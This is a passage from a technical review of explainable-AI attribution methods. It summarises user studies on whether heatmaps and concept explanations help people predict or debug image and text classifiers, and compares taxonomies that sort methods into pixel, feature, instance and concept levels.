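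Fel describes another control group, which saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image. These maps contain no information about the model, so this group tests whether an extra picture of any kind helps by making people pay more attention.

Fel and colleagues used this benchmark to compare CRAFT with heatmaps and with the older concept method ACE. In the first task, a biased model distinguished huskies from wolves. The second used photographs of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and the third concerned a model's mistakes with kit foxes and red foxes. These are some of the utility scores:

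| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the husky task, people who trained with the full version of CRAFT correctly predicted the model's output 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. Heatmaps also beat no explanation in the first two tasks. Without the maps that locate the concepts, CRAFT was only slightly ahead of Grad-CAM for huskies and slightly behind the plain gradient for leaves. ACE did worse than Grad-CAM in all three tasks. The results therefore support CRAFT's combination of concepts and locations more than concept-based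 explanations in general.

No method helped with the foxes, and the concept methods scored lowest there. Fel concludes from the benchmark that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The uninformative maps lowered accuracy in two of the three tasks, but only slightly.

CRAFT's advantage disappeared when another group repeated the comparison. *VisionLogic* (2025) recruited 531 people, of whom 465 passed the screening, and reran each method on adapted datasets. Images of otters and beavers replaced the leaf images, which were no longer available.

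| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

In the husky task, the 35 people who saw CRAFT explanations averaged 61%, and the 25 who saw no explanations averaged 68%. This difference was not statistically significant, so the result shows neither benefit nor harm from CRAFT. This was the only task in which people who saw VisionLogic explanations did significantly better than those who saw none.

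Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The second study displayed all the explanations as boxes around image regions, whereas CRAFT normally uses heatmaps to locate its concepts. People without explanations also did better than in the first study, which left less room for improvement. In both studies, the researchers' own method performed best. An independent comparison that kept each method's usual display would be more convincing than either study.

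VisionLogic's success is also ambiguous evidence for concepts. It explains predictions with single neurons from the last hidden layer and finds image regions that, when blurred, switch those neurons off. One of these neurons responds to both fox ears and church tops. VisionLogic calls its explanations concepts, but they are built from the network's internal units, which may combine several concepts.

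Concepts have also helped people predict the outputs of text classifiers. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's outputs for beer reviews and news articles. With explanations from ConceptSHAP, they were right 83% of the time for reviews and 78% for articles. With the paper's own method, ECO-Concept, they were right 98% and 87% of the time. Older concept methods improved accuracy over no explanation, even though people had little confidence in them. Unlike in the image benchmark, participants could see the explanations while predicting, so a concept that reveals a review's sentiment could have let them predict the output without learning how the model works.

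### How accurate a heatmap has to be

A heatmap might fail to help people because it misrepresents the model or because they can't use it even when it is right. Comparisons between existing methods can't separate these causes, since the methods also differ in appearance and complexity. Images add another difficulty, because people can often work out the answer from the picture alone.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial curves. Each curve had many random bumps, but a single peak or valley determined its class. A heatmap marked the location of this feature, and people had to see for themselves whether it was a peak or a valley. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the true location by a set amount. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted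 the AI's answers for 20 more, with guessing expected to be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true location | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Faithfulness clearly affected accuracy. Accuracy was lower at 70% faithfulness than at 85%, but the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A small gain on a computational test of faithfulness may therefore make no difference to users.

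Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. In the first group, some participants reached high accuracy while others stayed near chance, and most couldn't name the pattern afterwards. Some people in the study predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so good predictions don't guarantee that someone can explain the model's rule.

People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, because real users don't know how faithful their heatmaps are. The task has little in common with recognising objects in photographs, but it isolates the effect of faithfulness much better than earlier comparisons did.

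### Errors nobody has warned about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared three of the four levels. They trained image classifiers to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the user study, 200 people assessed a dog-breed classifier using SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores or a ranking of training images. A control condition showed only the predictions. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for use, and gave their reasons. The researchers warned one of the two groups about possible flaws.

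Of the explanation types, only concept scores helped people detect the flaw, and only when people had been warned and the flaw was visible. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, so inexperience can't fully explain these results.

The researchers' computational tests suggest a reason. When an image did not contain the flaw, the explanations did not show conclusively whether the model relied on it. A hospital tag can't receive credit in an X-ray without one. The user has to find an image with the tag or, for TCAV, think of testing "tag" as a concept. Heatmaps also caused false alarms by highlighting such features for models that did not depend on them.

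These results fit with those of the CRP study, in which people knew about the border and every image contained it. In both studies, explanations above the pixel level helped people confirm a suspected flaw. Discovering an unsuspected flaw is harder, but methods that extract concepts automatically might help, since the user doesn't have to think of the concept first. The husky task comes close to testing this, because participants must work out the biased model's rule, but CRAFT's two results on that task conflict.

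### Heatmaps and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also describe a large 2021 study of image tasks by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the training images most similar to the one in question. Baer and colleagues add that participants often succeeded even when the heatmaps located the object badly, so they may have relied mainly on their own eyesight.

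This result supports explaining predictions with examples, but it isn't evidence for instance-level attribution, because similar images aren't necessarily influential. Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by influence, and the ranking didn't help people find errors, even after a warning.

### Concepts that look right

Many studies test only whether people can recognise a concept. In one by Fel and colleagues, people looked for the odd one out among five image crops, four of which showed the same concept from CRAFT. The 36 machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and the 37 other participants 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match highlighted concepts with example images and describe them in a word or two. Such tests show whether a concept is coherent and easy to name, but a concept that plays no part in the model's prediction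 could also pass them.

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people notice when concepts reveal a fault. The 59 participants saw photographs of people near railway tracks and a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. Five other photographs illustrated what the AI had considered similar. If all five shared the original's background, the AI was presumably relying on the scenery, which has nothing to do with the danger. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

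| Feature | Rating when all five matched the original | Rating when they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rightly preferred consistency in the relevant features. They should have preferred varied backgrounds, but on average they favoured identical ones by a small, statistically non-significant margin. Only 5 of the 59 people favoured varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 favoured identical ones by that much. When the AI was inconsistent about distance, identical backgrounds raised its ratings.

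An instruction video had warned all participants that too much similarity could mean that an AI would fail on other images. In practice the problem would often be harder to see, because an AI might rely on sunny weather or rural scenery even if no scene repeated exactly. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged how relevant the features were to danger instead of what the AI had learned. In an earlier experiment by Müller, reported in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), people also rated sensible generalisations, such as "being on the tracks", as low as systematic mistakes.

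The studies in which concepts helped people find biases mostly used flaws that are easy to isolate, such as a tag or a border, which may explain why they seem to conflict with these findings. In the railway study, people had to notice a repeated background across several complete scenes and recognise that the repetition was a bad sign. The study was also far from real use, since its participants weren't railway experts and its AI was simulated.

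Explanations can mislead users of language models as well as users of image classifiers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more wrong answers from language models when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

### Decisions made with a model's help

People often want to make a better decision rather than understand the model. Two recent studies tested decision-making with concept bottleneck models, which calculate their predictions from a list of named concepts. Participants could see the concepts the model had detected, and some could also change them and watch the prediction update.

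*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total. In the first, 363 participants each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with help from a model that was right about eight of them. The model's six concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request".

| Help from the model | Participants' accuracy |
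|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Predicted label only | 81% |
| Label and concepts | 83% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. But when the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label, so the concepts apparently helped some people reject bad predictions.

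In the second experiment, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that concepts can improve on a label alone, but only when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and users actively change them.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Showing them concepts such as the total value of their cards raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. These figures are rough because each group had only about 13 people. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further improvement.

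They also asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions. The model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly, yet participants who left its concepts unchanged agreed with it 82% of the time, which the researchers interpret as too much trust. Adding heatmaps to the concepts raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%, but with so few participants, the increase could be due to chance.

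Neither study compared concepts with heatmaps alone, and the displays didn't show how much each concept contributed to the prediction. The studies are therefore better evidence for showing people a model's intermediate findings than for concept attribution.

### Which level has support for which outcome

The evidence is uneven across the levels. CRP and the full version of CRAFT need their own row because they combine locations with channels or concepts.

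| Level | Preference | Prediction | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | High clarity ratings, even for maps that barely helped | Better than no explanation in two of three image tasks | Near chance with integrated gradients; no help from SmoothGrad |
| Feature | Little evidence | Grad-CAM helped in two of three tasks, VisionLogic clearly in one | Grad-CAM often exposed a known flaw but caused many false alarms |
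| Instance | Little evidence | Little evidence | No help from influence rankings |
| Concept | Often recognisable, but people may accept irrelevant features | Conflicting for images, positive for text | TCAV helped with known, visible flaws only |
| Combined | CRP seemed less clear than ordinary heatmaps | CRAFT was best in two tasks, but a later study found no benefit | CRP was best for a known flaw |

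None of these studies compared all four levels on the same model and task. Most used image classifiers, and the same methods gave different results on different tasks. The largest gap in the evidence is at the instance level, because showing people similar examples doesn't test whether knowing which training examples influenced a model helps them predict its output.

It is also unclear how much each part of a combined explanation contributes to its benefit. *FaCT* (2025) includes a survey, with 38 complete responses, whose design is suited to such questions. Participants saw the same concepts with or without pixel attributions, and no participant saw both versions of a concept. The survey was about how interpretable the concepts were, but the same design would also work for studies of prediction and error finding.

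## Published taxonomies of attribution work and where methods fall

Researchers classify explanation methods by many criteria other than level. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, counted six new taxonomies from 2021 and compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Some taxonomies group methods by how they extract information from a model, for example by altering the input or following gradients. Others group them by the form of their output, such as a list of scores, a simpler substitute model or a set of examples. Another approach describes each method along several independent dimensions, such as whether it is local or global. A few papers mix all these criteria.

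Taxonomies that mix several criteria are the hardest to use. Their final categories are usually simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME applied to a photograph belongs to all four, because it fits a simple model, scores superpixels, displays them as a picture and explains one prediction. Speith objects that papers often present their categories as mutually exclusive even though one method can belong to several. This problem is smaller when a taxonomy sorts methods by a single criterion.

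### The question behind each taxonomy

Zhang and colleagues group attribution methods by whether they credit input features, training data or the model's components. They then divide each group by technique into perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. The resulting grid has empty cells, which they present as ideas for research. One of these was for methods that use second derivatives to credit components. Zhang and Wang's 2026 correction to attribution patching, which measures the curvature of the network after a component, now fits there. This suggests that the grid can point to useful new methods, whether or not it inspired this one.

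The grid has no column for concepts. Zhang and colleagues also file sparse autoencoders under components but outside the three techniques. Sparse autoencoders fit none of the three because they only supply the units, and a separate calculation, such as multiplying each coefficient by a gradient, assigns the credit.

Sarpong and Commey sort methods for input features by the assumptions behind the scores. They identify five choices:

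- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The reference is the input used for comparison.
- The path is the route from the reference to the actual input.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs the method tries.
- The conservation rule determines what quantity passes back through the layers.

The unit of attribution appears in their checklist for reporting results but is not one of the five choices. They ask researchers to state whether they scored pixels, superpixels, tokens or something else, and warn that scores for different units are not directly comparable unless the grouping is known. There is a good case for making the unit a sixth choice. In the toy network, with the same baseline and meaning of absence, occlusion credits add up to 5 for single pixels but to 3 for the pairs {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}.

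Sarpong and Commey also use their scheme to interpret conflicts between methods. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then that they define absence and the baseline in the same way, and then how large their approximation errors are. They count a conflict as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. This would prevent many false alarms, but it leaves little to learn from disagreement, since methods that match in all these respects will mostly compute the same thing.

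Deng and colleagues group attribution methods by their formulas into seven families: modified gradients, gradient times input, layer-by-layer propagation, perturbation, searches for an influential subset of the input, local substitute models and attention weights. They call the families distinct but also report that one modified-gradient formula covers methods from two of them, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

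The *Methods Overview* chapter of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition, 2025) gives a simple example of how a method that uses a model's coefficients and one that treats the model as a black box can produce the same numbers. In a linear model, multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product gives the Shapley values. For example, if the prediction is 2·x1 + x2, the input is (3, 1) and the average values are (1, 1), the products are 6 and 1 and their averages are 2 and 1, so the Shapley values are 4 and 0.

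*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* discusses how to divide a hidden layer into single neurons, positions, channels or groups found by matrix factorisation. The best groups depend on the purpose, even within one layer of one network. They should reproduce the activations to show what the network detected, the gradients to show what would change its behaviour, and the attributions to explain its present behaviour.

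Mutahar and Miller use only two main categories for images, pixel-based and concept-based, which leaves no obvious place for methods that attribute a prediction to channels or training examples.

Many taxonomies separate local from global explanations. *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives an example of a global explanation: how strongly a banded texture is related to the class "zebra" as a whole. Speith mentions a proposed intermediate category, the cohort, for explanations that cover a group of inputs.

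An attribution's scope, local or global, doesn't determine its unit, although some taxonomies link the two. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) describes methods based on a network's internal representations as global, because they reflect everything the network has learned. But an attribution to an internal unit can also be local, like the 2 points that h1 gets for the toy image.

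The word "level" has other meanings in this literature. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), it refers to whether a single neuron or a whole layer represents a concept. The layer-level methods include concept activation vectors, which need one yes-or-no classifier per concept, and probes, which the survey describes as classifiers that choose among several labels, such as parts of speech. *CHAIN* (2020), a method that explains image classifiers through nested concepts, uses "instance-level" for the explanation of a single image, and *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* uses "instance-wise" in the same sense.

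### Where the four levels come from

Molnar's book comes closest to the four levels. It has five chapters on neural networks, and *Methods Overview* assigns a question to each:

- Learned features: what features did the network learn?
- Saliency maps: how did each pixel contribute to a prediction?
- Concepts: which concepts did the network learn?
- Adversarial examples: how can people fool the network?
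- Influential instances: how much did a training example influence a prediction?

The chapters on saliency maps, concepts and influential instances correspond to the pixel, concept and instance levels. The chapter on learned features covers the same internal units as the feature level, but it describes what they have learned, not how much each one contributed to an output. Adversarial examples are altered inputs that make a network fail, so they are not a form of attribution. LIME and SHAP, which can credit regions, words and table columns, appear in another part of the book because they work with any model. The chapter *Saliency Maps* calls pixel attribution a special case of feature attribution, so the book places pixels within the feature category rather than in a separate one.

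*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sorts explanations by form. Its categories include feature-based, example-based and concept-based explanations. They also include substitute models and explanations in ordinary language, which need not assign credit.

None of these taxonomies has exactly the four levels of pixel, feature, instance and concept. The four-level scheme combines parts of several taxonomies, and the table shows which ones contribute to each level. A dash means that a taxonomy has no clear counterpart to that level.

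| Level | Zhang and colleagues | Molnar | Mutahar and Miller | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Input features | Saliency maps | Pixel-based | – |
| Feature: regions, words, columns | Input features | LIME and SHAP | – | Positions in a layer |
| Feature: internal units | Model components | Learned features, without credit | – | Neurons, channels, groups |
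| Instance | Training data | Influential instances | – | – |
| Concept | – | Concepts | Concept-based | – |

The contrast between pixels and concepts comes from work on image classifiers, and the instance level comes from research on training data. The feature level is the least natural of the four because it combines parts of the input with parts of the model. It includes both the larger input features in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, such as superpixels, and network components such as channels. Researchers call both "features", but that is a weak reason to treat them as one level.

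A better reason is that some units belong to both groups. A position in a convolutional layer is a set of activations that also corresponds to a region of the image. Still, a scheme with five levels would be just as defensible, and Zhang and colleagues' separation is clearer when it matters whether the evidence is in the input or in the network.

### What receives the number

The classification below places each method by what it assigns attribution scores to, whether pixels, features, instances or concepts. Almost every method for images can display its results as a heatmap, so the display is little help in identifying the level. The techniques are those of Zhang and colleagues, extended to concepts.

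| Method | What receives the number | Level | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | A pixel | Pixel | Gradient |
| Single-pixel occlusion | A pixel | Pixel | Perturbation |
| LIME | A superpixel or word | Feature | Linear approximation |
| XRAI | An image region | Feature | Gradient |
| Explain Any Concept | A segment of one image | Feature | Perturbation |
| Grad-CAM | A position in a layer | Feature | Gradient |
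| Conductance | A neuron | Feature | Gradient |
| Activation patching | A component of the network | Feature | Perturbation |
| COAR | A filter or attention head | Feature | Linear approximation |
| Influence functions | A training example | Instance | Gradient |
| Data Shapley | A training example | Instance | Perturbation |
| Datamodels | A training example | Instance | Linear approximation |
| TCAV | A concept chosen by the user | Concept | Gradient |
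| ConceptSHAP | A concept found in the activations | Concept | Perturbation |
| CONE-SHAP | A group of similar segments from many images | Concept | Perturbation |

None of the concept methods in the table uses linear approximation to calculate credit. TCAV fits a linear classifier, but only to find the concept's direction. A method could, however, switch concepts on and off at random and fit a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does with superpixels.

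Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI and conductance, two methods that build on integrated gradients but score different units. XRAI scores each region by adding up its pixel scores and dividing the sum by the region's area. In the toy network, integrated gradients gives the pixels scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the regions {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} have sums of 2 and 1, and XRAI scores of 1 and ½. These scores no longer add up to the output of 3, because dividing by area measures how concentrated the credit is.

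Conductance follows the same path from baseline to input but measures how much of the change in output passes through each neuron. In the toy network, it assigns 2 to h1 and 1 to h2. All three methods rely on the same gradients but assign credit to pixels, regions and neurons respectively.

Deng and colleagues group Grad-CAM with gradient times input, and Zhang and colleagues list it among gradient methods for input features. *Saliency Maps* treats it as pixel attribution and groups it with plain gradients. For plain gradients, a positive score means that increasing a pixel's colour values would raise the class probability.

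That interpretation doesn't work for Grad-CAM, which multiplies averaged gradients by the activations of a hidden layer. In the earlier example with channels for ears and grass, Grad-CAM gave the right-hand position a value of +1. But the gradients there were 0 and −1, so slightly increasing either activation would not have raised the class score.

Sarpong and Commey describe Grad-CAM and its relatives as attributions to an intermediate layer, enlarged to the size of the image. This agrees with the placement rule, which puts Grad-CAM at the feature level.

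Explain Any Concept belongs to the feature level because it attributes a prediction to segments of a single image. CONE-SHAP, the method in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, also calculates Shapley values with segments, but it belongs to the concept level, even when it explains a single image with a heatmap. It divides many images of a class into segments at three sizes and, like ACE, treats a set of similar segments as one concept.

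**Sparse-autoencoder features.** These attributions assign a score to a direction in activation space. The direction is a concept if people can recognise what it represents, and otherwise it is an internal unit at the feature level. Two directions from the same dictionary can therefore be at different levels, and one could move to the concept level if a later study finds a clear meaning for it. It is safer to report a direction as an internal unit until people have tested its label.

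Text tokens are harder to assign to a level. Like pixels, they are the smallest pieces of the input, but the model first turns each token into a list of numbers (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B). Integrated gradients gives each number a score, and the sum of these scores is the token's attribution. By this reasoning, a token is a group of input values and belongs to the feature level.

By the same reasoning, a colour pixel would also be a group, because it consists of three values for red, green and blue. The level therefore has to depend on meaning. The word "awful" tells a reader something by itself and one pixel hardly ever does, so whole words belong at the feature level. A fragment such as "ing" is a borderline case. Stating that the scores belong to tokens is more informative than arguing about the level.

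Attribution methods normally score one occurrence of a word in one text. Averaging the scores of "awful" over a thousand reviews gives a global score for the word itself. The word is closer to a concept than any single occurrence is, because it recurs across inputs.

The rule also shows when a method isn't attribution. Anchors, which Sarpong and Commey also discuss, finds conditions that almost guarantee a prediction. Suppose the toy network answers "yes" when its score is at least 2. The condition "x1 and x2 are both white" then guarantees a "yes", because h1 alone contributes 2. This explanation is useful, but it assigns no numbers to x1 and x2. Other methods assign each number to a pair of units. For example, concept relevance propagation can credit a pixel together with a channel, so it belongs to two levels.

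### Whether the levels form a ladder

The order pixel, feature, instance, concept suggests a progression from fine detail to broad summary. Mutahar and Miller's scheme suggests a similar one, since it links pixels to a network's lower layers and concepts to its higher layers.

One step between levels, from pixels to regions, is a real part-whole relation, and regions can be parts of larger regions. If a method such as integrated gradients assigns credit to every pixel, the credit of a region of any size can be the sum of its pixels' credits.

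The concept level can also have levels within it. *CHAIN* explains an object through its parts and the parts through their materials. In one example, the network infers "horse" from "torso", and "torso" from the material of the skin. Each step goes back to an earlier layer, where units respond to smaller areas of the image.

Regions relate to concepts differently, as examples rather than parts. A striped patch on one zebra is an example of "striped", so adding more patches to the region doesn't turn it into a concept. Concepts also aren't always larger than regions. "Striped" may apply to a few square centimetres of fur, while a sepia tone can affect the entire photograph.

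Internal units don't fit between pixels and concepts either. The toy unit h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is a calculation step that combines two pixels, and its meaning depends on that formula as well as on the pixels.

Training examples do not fit into this ordering of levels. Credit to pixels, internal units and concepts depends on the trained network and the input, together with choices such as the baseline. Credit to training examples also depends on how training produced the network's weights. In the toy training set, adding a copy of image A changes neither weight in the last layer, so the network and the credits of all its pixels and hidden units stay the same. But the Shapley value of A falls from 2 to 1, because A now shares its credit with the copy.

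No grouping of the pixels in the explained image could produce this change, because each pixel's credit stayed the same. A training example is therefore a cause from another stage of the process, not a coarser kind of pixel or region.

Bacha and George's work on training features attributes predictions to pixels in training images, which are distinct from the pixels of the image being explained. Training data has its own scale, which runs from single pixels or tokens through whole examples to larger groups, such as all the photographs from one source. "Instance" is one position on that scale rather than a step between features and concepts.

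Two separate properties describe the units of attribution better than a single scale does. The first is whether a method credits the input, the network or the training data, which is how Zhang and colleagues divide the field. The second is how finely the method divides whichever of these it credits. Pixels and superpixels differ only in size because both are parts of the input, whereas training examples are a different kind of unit.

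Concepts don't fit neatly into this scheme, because a property such as "striped" can describe a region of the input, a direction in a layer's activations or a set of training photographs. Papers that attribute a prediction to a concept should therefore specify where they measure it. TCAV measures the effect of a direction in the network's activations, which is different from the effect of removing every striped photograph from the training set.

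For a practical problem, it makes sense to decide first where to look for the source of credit, such as the input or the training data. Someone who wants to know whether a watermark raised an image's score needs to examine parts of the input, and can then choose between pixels and regions. Finding out which photographs led the network to use the watermark requires attribution to training examples, because a heatmap of the new image can't identify them, however detailed.
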